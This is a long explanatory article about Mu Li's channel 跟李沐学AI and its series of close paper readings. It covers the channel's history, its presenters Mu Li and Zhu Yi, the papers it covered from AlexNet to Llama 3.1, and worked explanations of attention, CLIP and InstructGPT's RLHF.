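# Mu Li's video channel 跟李沐学AI and its close readings of deep learning papers

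## The channel, the people who make it and its history

跟李沐学AI ("Learn AI with Mu Li") is a Chinese-language video channel about artificial intelligence. Mu Li, a machine-learning researcher and company founder, runs it on YouTube and the Chinese video platform Bilibili. The channel's best-known series is 论文精读 (close paper reading), in which a presenter goes through a research paper section by section, often paragraph by paragraph. Most episodes last between forty-five minutes and an hour and a half.

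Li keeps a public index of the series, *深度学习论文精读* ("Close reading of deep learning papers"), on the code-hosting site GitHub under the username mli. It lists 59 videos, from 6 October 2021 to 4 September 2024. All 59 have Bilibili links, and 47 have YouTube links. In the early months Li also posted to Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but the Zhihu links stop in March 2022. Bilibili seems to be the channel's main platform, so people who watch only on YouTube may have missed some videos.

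Nearly all the papers are about neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. Most current language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017 based on attention, a calculation that sets how much each part of the input counts when the network processes another part. In pre-training, such a model learns from a very large body of general text, usually by predicting the next word, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which comes later, people compare the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. The series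 covered the Transformer in its first month and reached RLHF at the end of December 2022, with the paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

### Mu Li

Li's early research dealt with how to train a model when the data no longer fit on one computer. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning* (Li, 2014), a set of conference slides from his time at Carnegie Mellon University, began with the task of predicting which advertisements people will click. A chart showed the training data for this task growing between 2010 and 2014, on an axis that ran to 700 terabytes.

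His answer was the parameter server. Some machines, the servers, split the current parameters among them. Each of the other machines, the workers, takes a share of the data, fetches the parameters it needs, calculates how to change them to reduce the error, and sends the changes back. The servers apply the changes, and the process repeats.

Distributed machine learning is difficult because the machines have to exchange data. According to notes someone took on his talk *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with System and Algorithm Co-design*, Li listed three obstacles: a network has about a tenth of the bandwidth of a computer's own memory, each synchronisation adds about a millisecond of delay, and jobs fail. Making all the workers wait for the slowest one leaves most of the machines idle, but if they don't wait, some calculate with outdated parameters. Li advised designing the algorithm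 and the system together, because an algorithm can be simpler when the system gives it enough support.

Years later, in April 2022, the series covered Li's own parameter server paper in a 97-minute video. Only the episode on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, is longer, by less than a minute.

The talk also covered MXNet, a software library that did for deep learning what the parameter server had done for machine learning more generally. A programmer describes a network in Python or another language, and the library works out the training calculations and spreads them over the available processors. Ten people wrote the 2015 paper that introduced it. Li's name comes second, but Minjie Wang, another of the ten, notes that the order is alphabetical. Chinese news outlets call Li one of MXNet's founders. MXNet is no longer being developed, and its repository is now a read-only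 archive.

Li went on to Amazon, where he became a senior principal scientist in the AI group of its cloud business. He also co-wrote *Dive into Deep Learning* (动手学深度学习), a free textbook that combines explanation, mathematics and code that readers can run and change. Li reports on his GitHub profile (mli) that more than 500 universities in some 70 countries, including Stanford, MIT and Cambridge, have taught from the Chinese or English edition. The figure doesn't show how much of the book each course uses.

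In 2023 he left the large company to found a small one, Boson AI, which makes AI models, mainly for speech. His co-founder was Alex Smola, his former doctoral adviser, according to *大神李沐杀入世界模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

### Zhu Yi

The channel's other known presenter is Zhu Yi (Yi Zhu in the English order). Zhu took a doctorate at the University of California, Merced, under Shawn Newsam, and defended a dissertation on video understanding in May 2019. Researchers in that field build programs that recognize what is happening in a video, such as which action a person is performing. At Amazon, Zhu was a senior applied scientist who worked with Li and Smola and contributed to open-source toolkits such as GluonCV, a library for computer vision. Like Li, Zhu then moved to Boson AI. By that time Zhu's interests had widened to large language models and models that handle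 several kinds of data at once.

It is hard to tell how the two divided the episodes or whether anyone else presented any, because the index lists each video's date, title, cover picture, length and links but not its presenter. The subjects give some hints. In April 2022 the channel released two survey episodes (串讲, episodes that cover a line of related papers in sequence) on video understanding. Their entries link to the survey of action recognition in video that Zhu and colleagues had released in December 2020. Li and Zhu each had at least one piece of their own research in the programme, so neither was an outside commentator on the field.

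### From the live course to weekly readings

Li taught *Dive into Deep Learning* live online, in Chinese, in 2021, and followed it with the paper series, whose first video appeared that October. He writes in mli's index that he leans towards papers the live course had not covered. The series is therefore something like a second stage, in which viewers who had learned the basic methods from the textbook could go on to the research literature with the same teacher. But the list also had to include the influential papers of the previous ten years.

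The first video, published on 6 October 2021, gives advice on how to read a paper and lasts under seven minutes. The first paper reading followed eight days later and covered AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that Li credits in the index with laying the ground for the deep learning boom. The channel had put out 14 videos by 20 December and 41 by the end of July 2022. That is nearly one a week over 42 weeks, which supports the series' reputation as a weekly one, at least for its first ten months.

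Some of the 41 were not paper readings. Short talks covered how to find research ideas and judge the value of one's own work, and four longer sessions in June and July 2022 went through *The Craft of Research*, a handbook from the University of Chicago Press. Li evidently intended these for viewers who wanted to do research as well as follow it.

The channel released videos less often after July 2022, with 13 in the next 35 weeks. It released none in August and none for seven weeks in early 2023. In one of the 13, Li spent 23 minutes discussing AutoCut, a small program he had made for cutting video. That video came before the episode on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. AutoCut lets its user edit a recording from a text editor, and Li still displays it on his GitHub profile next to the textbook and the paper series.

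### The pause and the return with Llama 3.1

On 23 March 2023 the channel released a video on four approaches to research in the era of large models. An episode on GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, followed a week later. After that, the index has no entry for sixteen months.

The likely reason is Boson AI, which was founded the same year and where both presenters went to work. This is an inference from the dates, and if the series was already slowing in the autumn of 2022, the company explains only part of the change.

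The series resumed on 31 July 2024 with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. This time the channel covered the paper in five parts: the introduction, the pre-training data, the model, the training infrastructure and the training process. The last part came out on 4 September. Each part is under 27 minutes, and together they last an hour and 44 minutes, slightly longer than the CLIP episode.

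The paper was closely related to the work of Li's new company, Boson AI. In June 2024 the company had released Higgs-Llama-3-70B, a chat model tuned for role-playing and built on Llama 3, the predecessor of the Meta model that the channel was now explaining. In August 2024 Li also gave a talk at Shanghai Jiao Tong University on the prospects of language models.

The fifth part on Llama 3.1 is the last known close paper reading. A copy of the index from about March 2025 lists nothing newer. By September 2026, at least one viewer was describing the series in the past tense, as a favourite from graduate school. None of this proves that Li has ended the series. He came back after a sixteen-month break following GPT-4, but the present gap has already lasted more than two years.

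### Product videos and a second company

The best-documented later video is a demonstration of Higgs Avatar v1, Boson AI's animated face for a voice assistant. Li posted it on Bilibili in the spring of 2026 after a year away from the platform, according to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Li Mu Returns to Bilibili with a Real-Time AI Avatar*, a condensed repost of a longer article. besthub.dev, which carries the repost, dates it to 22 May 2026, so the video must have come out by then. If "a year" is accurate, Li's previous video there was posted around spring 2025.

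The avatar starts from a single still picture of a face. While the assistant listens and talks, the system generates each frame with matching lip movements and expressions, whereas older digital presenters play recorded clips or follow preset templates. Each frame takes about 16 milliseconds on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. Natural conversation needs 16 frames a second, which allows 62.5 milliseconds per frame. According to the repost, one processor can handle eight conversations at once. Generating frames one at a time would allow just under four, so the system presumably processes frames from several conversations together. Intended uses include customer support, sales and interview coaching.

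Boson AI's products still use techniques that a viewer of the paper readings would recognise. In June 2026 LMSYS's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS on SGLang-Omni* (2026) described the company's newest speech generator, a model of about four billion parameters built on Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba. An encoder first turns sound into codes, using 25 frames a second and eight codes per frame. The model takes a mixed sequence of text and sound codes and generates new sound codes step by step, as a language model generates words. A decoder then turns these into sound. In Boson AI's own tests on 111 languages and dialects, the error rate was below ten per cent for 100 of them. The company sells this technology mainly as voice agents for businesses, and its home page, *Turn voice interaction into business advantages*, offers one agent for sales and another for customer support.

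Li has kept up some teaching outside the channel. In September 2026 he took questions on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. 网易's *快去提问！沐神空降小红书，在线答疑* (2026), an article on the NetEase portal, collected his replies. The headline uses his nickname, 沐神, roughly "Mu the god". Many of the questions came from students and programmers asking what was still worth learning now that AI writes code. Li said they might not have to write code themselves but did have to be able to review it. Someone asked whether a person building a small network from scratch still needed the techniques of a few years ago. Li thought so, because one should at least understand how the network works underneath. Much the same reason could be given for closely reading AlexNet nine years after its publication.

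Two months later Aimotion, a Silicon Valley company that sells AI for sales and marketing, mainly to the car industry, announced Li as co-founder and chief technology officer. 量子位's *李沐加盟的Aimotion，是一家什么AI公司？* (2026) reports that he keeps the same two titles at Boson AI. The two companies plan to build what they call an industrial-grade world model. While most world models predict how physical scenes unfold, this one would represent business rules and how customers reach a decision, so that an AI agent could plan a sale that takes weeks. The 量子位 and 新智元 reports both follow the company's announcement closely, and neither describes a finished system. 新智元 adds that many people in Chinese technology circles know Li from the textbook and from the videos in which he reads papers on Bilibili.

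## Which papers the series covered

Li says in his index that he chooses papers that have been influential in deep learning within the past ten years, or that are recent and interesting. Viewers can suggest papers on the repository's discussion page, but he doesn't mark which papers came from their suggestions.

The series covered both older papers and new ones. AlexNet was nine years old when the channel covered it in October 2021. MAE, a method for training image models, was less than a month old when the channel covered it that December. GPT-4 was sixteen days old at the time of its video.

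### Counting the recordings

The index contains a log of finished recordings and a set of tables that sort papers by topic, with a tick beside each paper the channel has covered. In the copy that ends in September 2024, the log has 59 recordings: 14 from 2021, 35 from 2022, and five each from 2023 and 2024. Together they last about 52 and a half hours. The topic tables list 90 papers, 59 of them ticked. The two totals match by coincidence, since a survey episode can cover several papers, Llama 3.1 took five videos, and some videos aren't about a paper.

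A line above the tables gives different figures, 67 papers in total and 32 recorded. Li seems to have typed this line by hand and later stopped updating it. The number of ticked papers reached 32 with the episode of 31 March 2022, and the number of videos reached 32 on 27 May, so he probably last updated the line that spring. SourcePulse's *paper-reading by mli*, an automatic summary of the repository, still showed both figures in June 2026.

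The topic tables are also out of date. They omit every paper that had its own episode between October 2022 and March 2023, including InstructGPT and GPT-4, so a count based on the tables alone would miss the channel's whole response to ChatGPT. The log is more reliable, but it has at least one error: the entries for MoCo and for the survey of contrastive learning link to the same YouTube video.

The 2024 copy also stops too early. SourcePulse lists Sora, OpenAI's video generator, among the papers covered, but the copy has no episode on it. *Research Report* (2026), an apparently machine-written analysis of a YouTube lecture, gives the lecture's title as 视频生成·下 ("Video generation, part two") and its number in the close paper readings as 55. Presumably there was also a part one, which would bring the total to at least 61 recordings. The lecture's date is unknown, but it discusses a paper from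 December 2024, so the series continued at least until that month and Llama 3.1 was not the last close paper reading.

The table below sorts the 59 recordings in the 2024 copy by subject. Some papers, such as DALL·E 2, could go under more than one heading.

| Subject | Recordings | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition and detection | 10 | 9 h 10 min |
| Video understanding | 4 | 3 h 45 min |
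| Images combined with text | 7 | 8 h 45 min |
| The Transformer, language models and code | 12 | 8 h 53 min |
| Systems for large-scale training | 5 | 5 h 27 min |
| Alignment and evaluation | 3 | 3 h 33 min |
| Other papers and reports | 7 | 7 h 29 min |
| Research advice and other talks | 11 | 5 h 27 min |

The series spends more than 21 hours on images and video and about 12 and a half on language models, including their alignment and evaluation. It began a year before ChatGPT, and much of it dates from a time when computer vision was at the centre of deep learning.

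### From AlexNet to GPT-3

The channel started with three papers that later episodes built on. AlexNet showed in 2012 that a deep network trained on graphics processors could recognise images far better than earlier methods. ResNet, from 2015, made much deeper networks trainable by adding the input of each block of layers to its output, so each block only has to learn a correction. AlexNet and ResNet each got a short retrospective, of 20 and 12 minutes respectively, and a full reading of just under an hour the next day. The 87-minute Transformer episode followed on 27 October 2021. In his one-line description, Li calls the Transformer the fourth major type of architecture, after the multilayer perceptron, the convolutional network and the recurrent network.

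In November the channel covered an introduction to graph neural networks, which work on linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, and then GAN, BERT and ViT. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. BERT learned language by filling in hidden words, and it helped make pre-training the normal first step in language processing. ViT cut a picture into patches and fed them to a Transformer as if they were words.

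December's papers were about learning from unlabelled pictures. MAE hides most of a picture's patches and trains a network to restore them, which is why Li describes it as the computer-vision version of BERT. MoCo uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar codes for two altered versions of the same picture and different codes for different pictures. A 92-minute survey episode on 20 December followed contrastive learning through a series of papers. The contrastive-learning table lists 13 papers from 2018 to 2021, all with ticks.

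The channel published a 98-minute episode on CLIP on 10 February 2022, after three readings in January that included AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. CLIP applied contrastive learning to pictures and their captions, so users could classify images by describing the categories in words. Two survey episodes that September covered work that built on CLIP. The related papers in the tables use CLIP or similar methods to find and outline objects, search videos, draw sketches and estimate depth.

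A 90-minute episode on 3 March covered GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The first GPT pre-trained a Transformer on text and then adapted it to each task. GPT-2 was larger and attempted tasks without that adaptation. GPT-3, about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Episodes over the next two weeks covered Codex, OpenAI's model for turning comments into code, and AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, which performed at about the level of an average competitor.

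### The systems behind large models

Between April and June 2022 the channel spent almost five and a half hours on five papers about training models across many processors, the subject of Li's own early research. The first was his parameter server paper, which dealt with conventional machine-learning models of up to hundreds of billions of parameters. The other four were mainly about large neural networks.

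Pathways, the newest of them, extended Google's programming library JAX to thousands of cores of the company's own TPU chips. The channel then went back to three older techniques:

- GPipe gives successive layers of a network to different processors and divides each batch of data into smaller pieces, so that the processors can work like an assembly line.
- Megatron-LM splits the calculations inside a layer, and several processors work on the same layer at once.
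- ZeRO saves memory. In ordinary parallel training every processor keeps a full copy of the parameters and of the other numbers needed to update them. With ZeRO each processor stores only a share and gets the rest from the others when it needs them.

Engineers can combine these methods, and a very large model usually needs more than one. The group therefore covered most of the background for the 25-minute part on training infrastructure in the Llama 3.1 series two years later.

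The papers covered in the second half of 2022 were more varied. DALL·E 2, covered in July, combined CLIP with a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. A 33-minute video in October covered chain of thought, a way of prompting language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Whisper, covered in November, is a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. The series also included a paper on document retrieval and the start of a two-part survey of models that combine images and text.

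### Alignment and evaluation

Only three of the 59 recordings are mainly about evaluation or alignment (the effort to make a model behave as people intend). They are the episodes on InstructGPT (29 December 2022), HELM (20 January 2023) and Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant (10 March 2023). Together they take up just under seven per cent of the running time. OpenAI's GPT-4 report also dealt with safety and testing, and including that episode raises the share to about nine per cent.

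InstructGPT used RLHF to make a language model follow instructions. Anthropic's researchers used the same general method to train an assistant and studied how making it harmless can conflict with making it helpful. For HELM, Stanford researchers tried to compare language models fairly by running 30 of them through a common set of tasks and measuring bias, toxicity and robustness as well as accuracy.

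Li covered two of these three papers long after they came out. The InstructGPT paper was almost ten months old when he recorded his reading, four weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's was eleven months old. HELM was only two months old. ChatGPT's success probably prompted these episodes, though Li gives no reason for the choice. He then covered the subject quickly, and four of the channel's six recordings from 29 December to 30 March were on these three papers and GPT-4.

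The count could be a little low. The Codex paper introduced a set of programming problems for testing models, and the last part on Llama 3.1 covers the training process, which included learning from human preferences. The titles don't show how much time the presenter spent on the test problems or on learning from preferences.

### Llama 3.1 and video generation

The channel returned in July 2024 with the Llama 3.1 paper, an obvious choice because Meta had described in unusual detail how it built a leading language model. The parts on data and infrastructure last about 49 minutes in total, compared with 37 for the parts on the model and the training process.

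The later episode on video generation compares Sora with Meta's Movie Gen and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. According to *Research Report*, the lecturer presents a three-stage design in which one network compresses the video, a Transformer generates new video in the compressed form, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Movie Gen shrinks a video eightfold in each of time, height and width, which leaves one position for every 512 in the original. A 16-second clip still comes to about 73,000 tokens, the units the Transformer processes. HunyuanVideo compresses time only fourfold.

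The lecturer also explains flow matching, a training method closely related to diffusion. Let *x*₀ be random noise and *x*₁ a real video in compressed form. Training picks a time *t* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − (1 − σₘᵢₙ)*t*) *x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

As *t* grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to video, and the small number σₘᵢₙ leaves a trace of noise at the end. The network takes *x*ₜ as input and learns to predict the direction of this line, *x*₁ − (1 − σₘᵢₙ) *x*₀. To make a new video, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

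Movie Gen's Transformer adapts the Llama 3 design, so this episode followed on from the previous series more closely than its title suggests. The lecturer also went beyond the papers, arguing that simulated worlds will be essential for artificial general intelligence, a claim that *Research Report* treats as speculation.

### Which episodes Zhu Yi presented

On the home page *About me*, Zhu points readers to the paper-reading series and mentions enjoying recording technical videos. The page doesn't list particular episodes, so the division of episodes between Zhu and Li has to be inferred.

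The four recordings on video understanding, from February to April 2022, fit Zhu's background best. The first covered Two-Stream, a 2014 design in which one network looks at still frames and another at optical flow, the movement of each point from one frame to the next. Zhu had two papers on estimating optical flow accepted in 2018. The second covered I3D, which turned image-recognition networks into video networks by extending their filters through time. The last two were survey episodes, which link to a survey Zhu co-wrote. Zhu's page also lists tutorials on video modelling at CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, in 2020 and 2021.

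*About me* also lists self-supervised learning (learning without human labels) and multimodal learning as research interests. These would fit the episodes on MoCo, contrastive learning, CLIP and its successors, and the surveys of image-and-text models. In November 2022, a month before the first of those surveys, a workshop accepted Zhu's paper on MixGen, a way to make extra training examples from image-text pairs. But plenty of researchers could explain CLIP, and Li may have presented some of these episodes. The same match between research and topic makes it likely that Li presented the parameter server episode, and perhaps the other four on training systems.

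### The papers left unread

In the 2024 copy, 31 papers have no tick, 20 of them on object detection or image generation. The channel covered only one of the ten detectors listed, DETR, and skipped the R-CNN family and three versions of YOLO, which engineers have used widely to locate objects in pictures. It covered only two of the 13 papers on generation, GAN and DALL·E 2, leaving out DDPM, the 2020 paper that did much to make diffusion models practical. Other omissions include AlphaGo, VGG (an influential image-recognition network from 2014) and Adam (one of the most common methods for adjusting a network's parameters).

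Li preferred papers outside his live course, which may explain some of the gaps. *Dive into Deep Learning* already teaches VGG, Adam and the R-CNN family, but it also teaches AlexNet, ResNet, BERT and the Transformer, and the channel read all four of those. Perhaps Li skipped to the newest work to save time, since DETR and DALL·E 2 are the most recent papers in their groups. DETR uses a Transformer to predict all the objects in a picture together, so viewers of the earlier episodes would have known its main component.

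Li has left no note explaining why the series did not cover the 31 papers, or whether he still planned to cover them. Viewers may still have heard about papers without a tick. DALL·E 2 would be hard to explain without some account of diffusion, and the ResNet paper compares its networks with VGG.

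## How a close reading works

Before his first close reading, Li made a video of under seven minutes on how to read a paper. *Guidelines on How to Read Papers*, a handbook for the PRADA Lab at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, takes its advice on choosing papers from that video. You start with the title, abstract and conclusion, and can also glance at the results and perhaps the diagram of the method. You then read the paper closely only if it bears on your question.

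For the close reading itself, the lab advises its members to follow up the relevant references, look for later work that cites the paper, and ask what motivated the research and where the method falls short. It is unclear how much of this advice also comes from Li.

Reading in stages is an old idea. Keshav (2016), in *How to Read a Paper*, recommended three passes because researchers spend hundreds of hours a year reading papers but are rarely taught how. The first pass gives the reader a general idea of the paper, and the second gives its content without the details. In the third, the reader tries to reconstruct the work. Li's opening step is similar to Keshav's, but there is no evidence that he took it from Keshav.

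The accounts of the Transformer and CLIP episodes below rely on viewers' notes, since no transcripts have turned up. No notes have turned up that clearly come from the episodes on AlexNet, InstructGPT and Anthropic's paper, or from the talks on research, so only the titles, dates and running times in Li's index are certain for those.

### From two videos to one

Li covered AlexNet in two separate videos. The title of the first, a 20-minute retrospective, describes it as a rereading, nine years on, of one of deep learning's founding works. The second goes through the paper paragraph by paragraph in 55 minutes. A viewer could therefore hear why the paper mattered before deciding whether to go on, much as Li recommends in the opening video.

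After ResNet, Li stopped splitting his readings and mostly put each one in a single video, starting with the Transformer. AlphaFold 2 was a partial exception, as he released a preview of three and a half minutes in January 2022, 18 days before the full episode.

Seventeen episode titles, the last from July 2022, contain the phrase 逐段精读, "close reading paragraph by paragraph". The phrase can't always be literally true, as the presenter must have skipped or summarised a good deal of the longer papers. The Transformer episode lasts 87 minutes, almost six for each of the paper's 15 pages, while CLIP's 48 pages got about two minutes each. Li covered the InstructGPT paper in 67 minutes, though he didn't use the phrase in that title. The paper is 68 pages long, according to the Chinese blog post *InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读*.

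### The Transformer

The Transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, was mainly about machine translation. The viewer who wrote *Reread Attention Is All You Need* (2022) links to Li's episode and follows the paper section by section, beginning with the problem. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a computer can't process all the words at once, and the network has trouble connecting words that are far apart. Convolutional networks can work in parallel, but they need several layers to connect distant words. Attention connects any two words directly:

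Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

For each word the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one such list per row, and *K*ᵀ is *K* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying *Q* by *K*ᵀ gives a score for every pair of words. The score is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The length of each query or key is *d*ₖ. Softmax then turns a row of scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

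*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The output for a word is the average of all the values, using these weights.

The note-taker explains in one line that without dividing the scores by √*d*ₖ, softmax would come close to picking only the largest score, and gradients would hardly get through. A gradient measures how much the error would change if a number in the network changed slightly, and training depends on it.

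The paper supports this with a statistical argument. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ. In the original model *d*ₖ is 64, so the scores have a standard deviation of 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores is common.

Suppose a word has only two others to attend to, with scores of 8 and 0. Without scaling, softmax gives them weights of about 0.9997 and 0.0003. If we first divide the scores by √64 = 8, they become 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. This has a large effect on training because the larger weight, *p*, changes with its softmax input at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.0003 without scaling and 0.197 with it. In terms of the original scores, the scaled rate is 0.197/8, or about 0.025, which is still more than 70 times the unscaled rate.

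The calculation does not depend on word order, so each word gets the same output even if we shuffle the words. The model therefore adds a pattern of sines and cosines, determined by the word's position, to each word's representation.

Li added a drawing that compares the Transformer with a recurrent network, and the note-taker reproduces it with credit. The drawing accompanies the point that the small network after each attention step can process every word separately and in parallel, because attention has already brought in what each word needs from the rest of the sentence.

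He also seems to have spent some time on layer normalisation, which "Attention Is All You Need" uses without much explanation. Normalising a set of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps them in a steady range during training. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, normalises each feature across all the examples in a batch, while layer normalisation works within a single example. According to the notes, batch normalisation also needs statistics for the whole dataset, which layer normalisation doesn't. "Attention Is All You Need" doesn't discuss batch normalisation, so the comparison must come from the episode or the note-taker.

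In this part of the notes, the viewer describes layer normalisation as working on all *n* × *d* numbers together for a sentence of *n* words with *d* features each. Standard Transformer code normalises each word's *d* numbers separately, so someone who wrote the code from these notes would build a slightly different network. It is unclear from the notes alone whether Li or the viewer made the mistake.

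The index also links to three texts that Li mentioned in the video. One is a survey of more than 200 pages, by over 100 Stanford authors, on the large pre-trained models that the Transformer made possible. Another is a study of layer normalisation. The third, *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2021), found that in a stack of attention layers with nothing else, the outputs for different words quickly become almost identical. The Transformer's small networks and its residual connections, which come from ResNet, prevent this.

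Engineers have since changed the normalisation step that Li stopped to explain. According to *CS336-Lec3 Architectures & Hyperparameters* (2025), notes on a Stanford course, newer Transformers normalise before each sub-layer instead of after it, which makes deep models more stable to train. Many also use RMSNorm, a version that needs less computation because it doesn't subtract the mean.

### CLIP

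Several viewers wrote up the CLIP episode, which Zhu may have presented. *CLIP Paper Walkthrough* cites the video of 10 February 2022 as its source and identifies the main change in the training task, which is that the model matches pictures with captions instead of predicting the captions word by word. Predicting the exact words is needlessly hard because one picture can have many correct descriptions. In OpenAI's experiments, the switch made training about four times more efficient.

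OpenAI collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. At each training step, one network turns *N* pictures into lists of numbers, and another does the same for their *N* captions. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*. The loss for picture *i*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

*L*ᵢ = −log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the softmax from the attention formula. Here it gives the weight of the correct caption among all *N*. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The same calculation also runs from each caption to all the pictures, and the final loss is the average of both. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step has over a billion possible combinations, of which only 32,768 are correct.

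The trained model can classify pictures into categories it wasn't trained on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. You put each category into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", and choose the sentence most similar to the picture. *打通文本图像的里程碑*, by another viewer who cites the episode, explains that sentences work better than single words because the model mostly saw sentences in training. Sentences also help with ambiguity, since "boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete. The template improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

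CLIP reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. In the Stanford course *BIODS 276*, Yeung-Levy and Wang compared this with the 11.4 per cent of a 2017 model that also learned from text. CLIP's developers at OpenAI had warned that the comparison was unfair, because CLIP had ten times as much data and took over a thousand times as much computation to train.

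One viewer's long summary of the episode includes the paper's limitations in some detail:

- CLIP was close to guessing on some tasks, such as counting objects.
- It got only 88 per cent on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits that looked unlike its training pictures.
- It could only choose from categories that the user supplied. Later models removed this limit by connecting an image network to a language model that writes its own answers.
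- The researchers had checked results on the test datasets many times while developing the model, so the tests weren't purely zero-shot.
- The training data came from the internet with little filtering, and the model could pick up social biases from them.

The presenter probably brought the paper up to date. The same summary lists MAE among the models that beat CLIP on ImageNet, but MAE came out months after the CLIP paper, so OpenAI's researchers can't have made that comparison. The channel had covered MAE two months before the CLIP video. The summary's writer also compares CLIP's training code with that of MoCo, which the series had recently covered too. These links would have helped regular viewers more than people who watched only the CLIP video.

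### InstructGPT and the alignment papers

The InstructGPT paper begins from the observation that a larger language model isn't necessarily better at doing what its user wants. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and the likeliest continuation of a question may not be a helpful answer. OpenAI adapted the model in three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to a range of prompts, such as a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts of this kind.
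2. The resulting model produced several answers to each prompt, and people ranked them. Ranking is cheaper than writing. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the model from step 1 towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept it from moving too far from where it had started.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If people preferred answer A to answer B, and the model scores them *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the loss is −log σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). The loss is 0.13 when A scores 2 higher than B, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Because the loss depends only on the difference, a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

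People who compared the results preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful and slightly less toxic, but it was little better on bias and still made simple mistakes. The preferences came from about 40 contractors, and the paper discusses whether such a small group could represent everyone who would use the model. OpenAI later used much the same method for ChatGPT, with changes to how it collected the data, according to *InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读*, which was written when friends kept asking about the new chatbot.

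All of this comes from the paper. Li's own view of alignment and its limits is harder to establish. *论文精读--InstructGPT* has the series' label in its title and goes through the paper in a similar way, but its author never mentions Li. The author complains that training on ever more data gives too little control, since a model can't learn what isn't in the data and may produce things it shouldn't. This complaint could come from the video or be the author's own opinion.

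The 62-minute episode on Anthropic's assistant is even less well documented. Li lists it only as "Anthropic LLM", which doesn't show whether he concentrated on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness or on how the company trained the model. There is no basis for comparing his two readings.

### Research craft and AutoCut

The day after the MAE episode, the channel released a talk of under six minutes on finding research ideas. Li numbered it "1", but the index has no second part. The channel released a ten-minute video in January 2022 on judging the value of one's own research, and a 14-minute one in February on reviewers' common complaint that a paper isn't novel enough. The February entry links to an essay by the computer-vision researcher Michael Black, who argues that reviewers confuse novelty with complexity and that a simple idea can be very novel.

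The four sessions on *The Craft of Research* last three hours and 17 minutes. According to their titles, the first three cover connecting with readers, the importance of the problem, and telling a story and making a claim. The last covers reasons, evidence and warrants. In the book, a warrant is the general principle that makes a reason count in favour of a claim. In the case of scaled attention, the claim is that dividing the scores by √*d*ₖ helps training. The reason is that unscaled scores push the weights close to 0 and 1, and the warrant is that softmax passes on very small gradients when its weights are that extreme. A reader who doesn't know the warrant can follow every sentence and still not see why the reason supports the claim.

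These sessions were about writing papers, but the same questions are useful for reading them. Li ran the sessions between close readings, and his reading of DALL·E 2 came a week after the second one.

AutoCut came from Li's work on the videos. It uses Whisper to transcribe a recording and puts the sentences in a text file. The user marks the ones to keep, and AutoCut cuts the video to match. This is much quicker than searching through an hour of footage for mistakes. Viewers also saw a practical use for Whisper a week before the channel explained how it worked.

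### Watching instead of reading

One objection to the series is that people will watch the videos and never open the papers. The presenter has already decided which paper deserves an hour and which pages to skip. Li tells viewers in the opening video to make these decisions themselves, but they get no practice at that by watching.

The long CLIP summary contains an error that probably came from mishearing "patch" as "batch". Its writer explains that the number in a model name such as ViT-B/32 is the batch size, the number of examples the network processes at once. The number is actually the patch size, the width in pixels of the squares into which the model cuts a picture. The summary quotes long passages of the paper in English. One of them mentions patches, and the Chinese translation beside it comes from someone else's blog. The writer therefore had the paper's text but still seems to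 have trusted the video.

The Transformer notes, however, have a Chinese heading that means "rereading *Attention Is All You Need* with Li Mu". The viewer had presumably read the paper before and was using the episode to understand it better. The episode would hardly have saved time, since it lasts 87 minutes, which is long enough to read the paper's 15 pages. Beginners also need things that the paper leaves out, such as the difference between the two kinds of normalisation, and many Chinese viewers find an explanation in their own language easier to follow.

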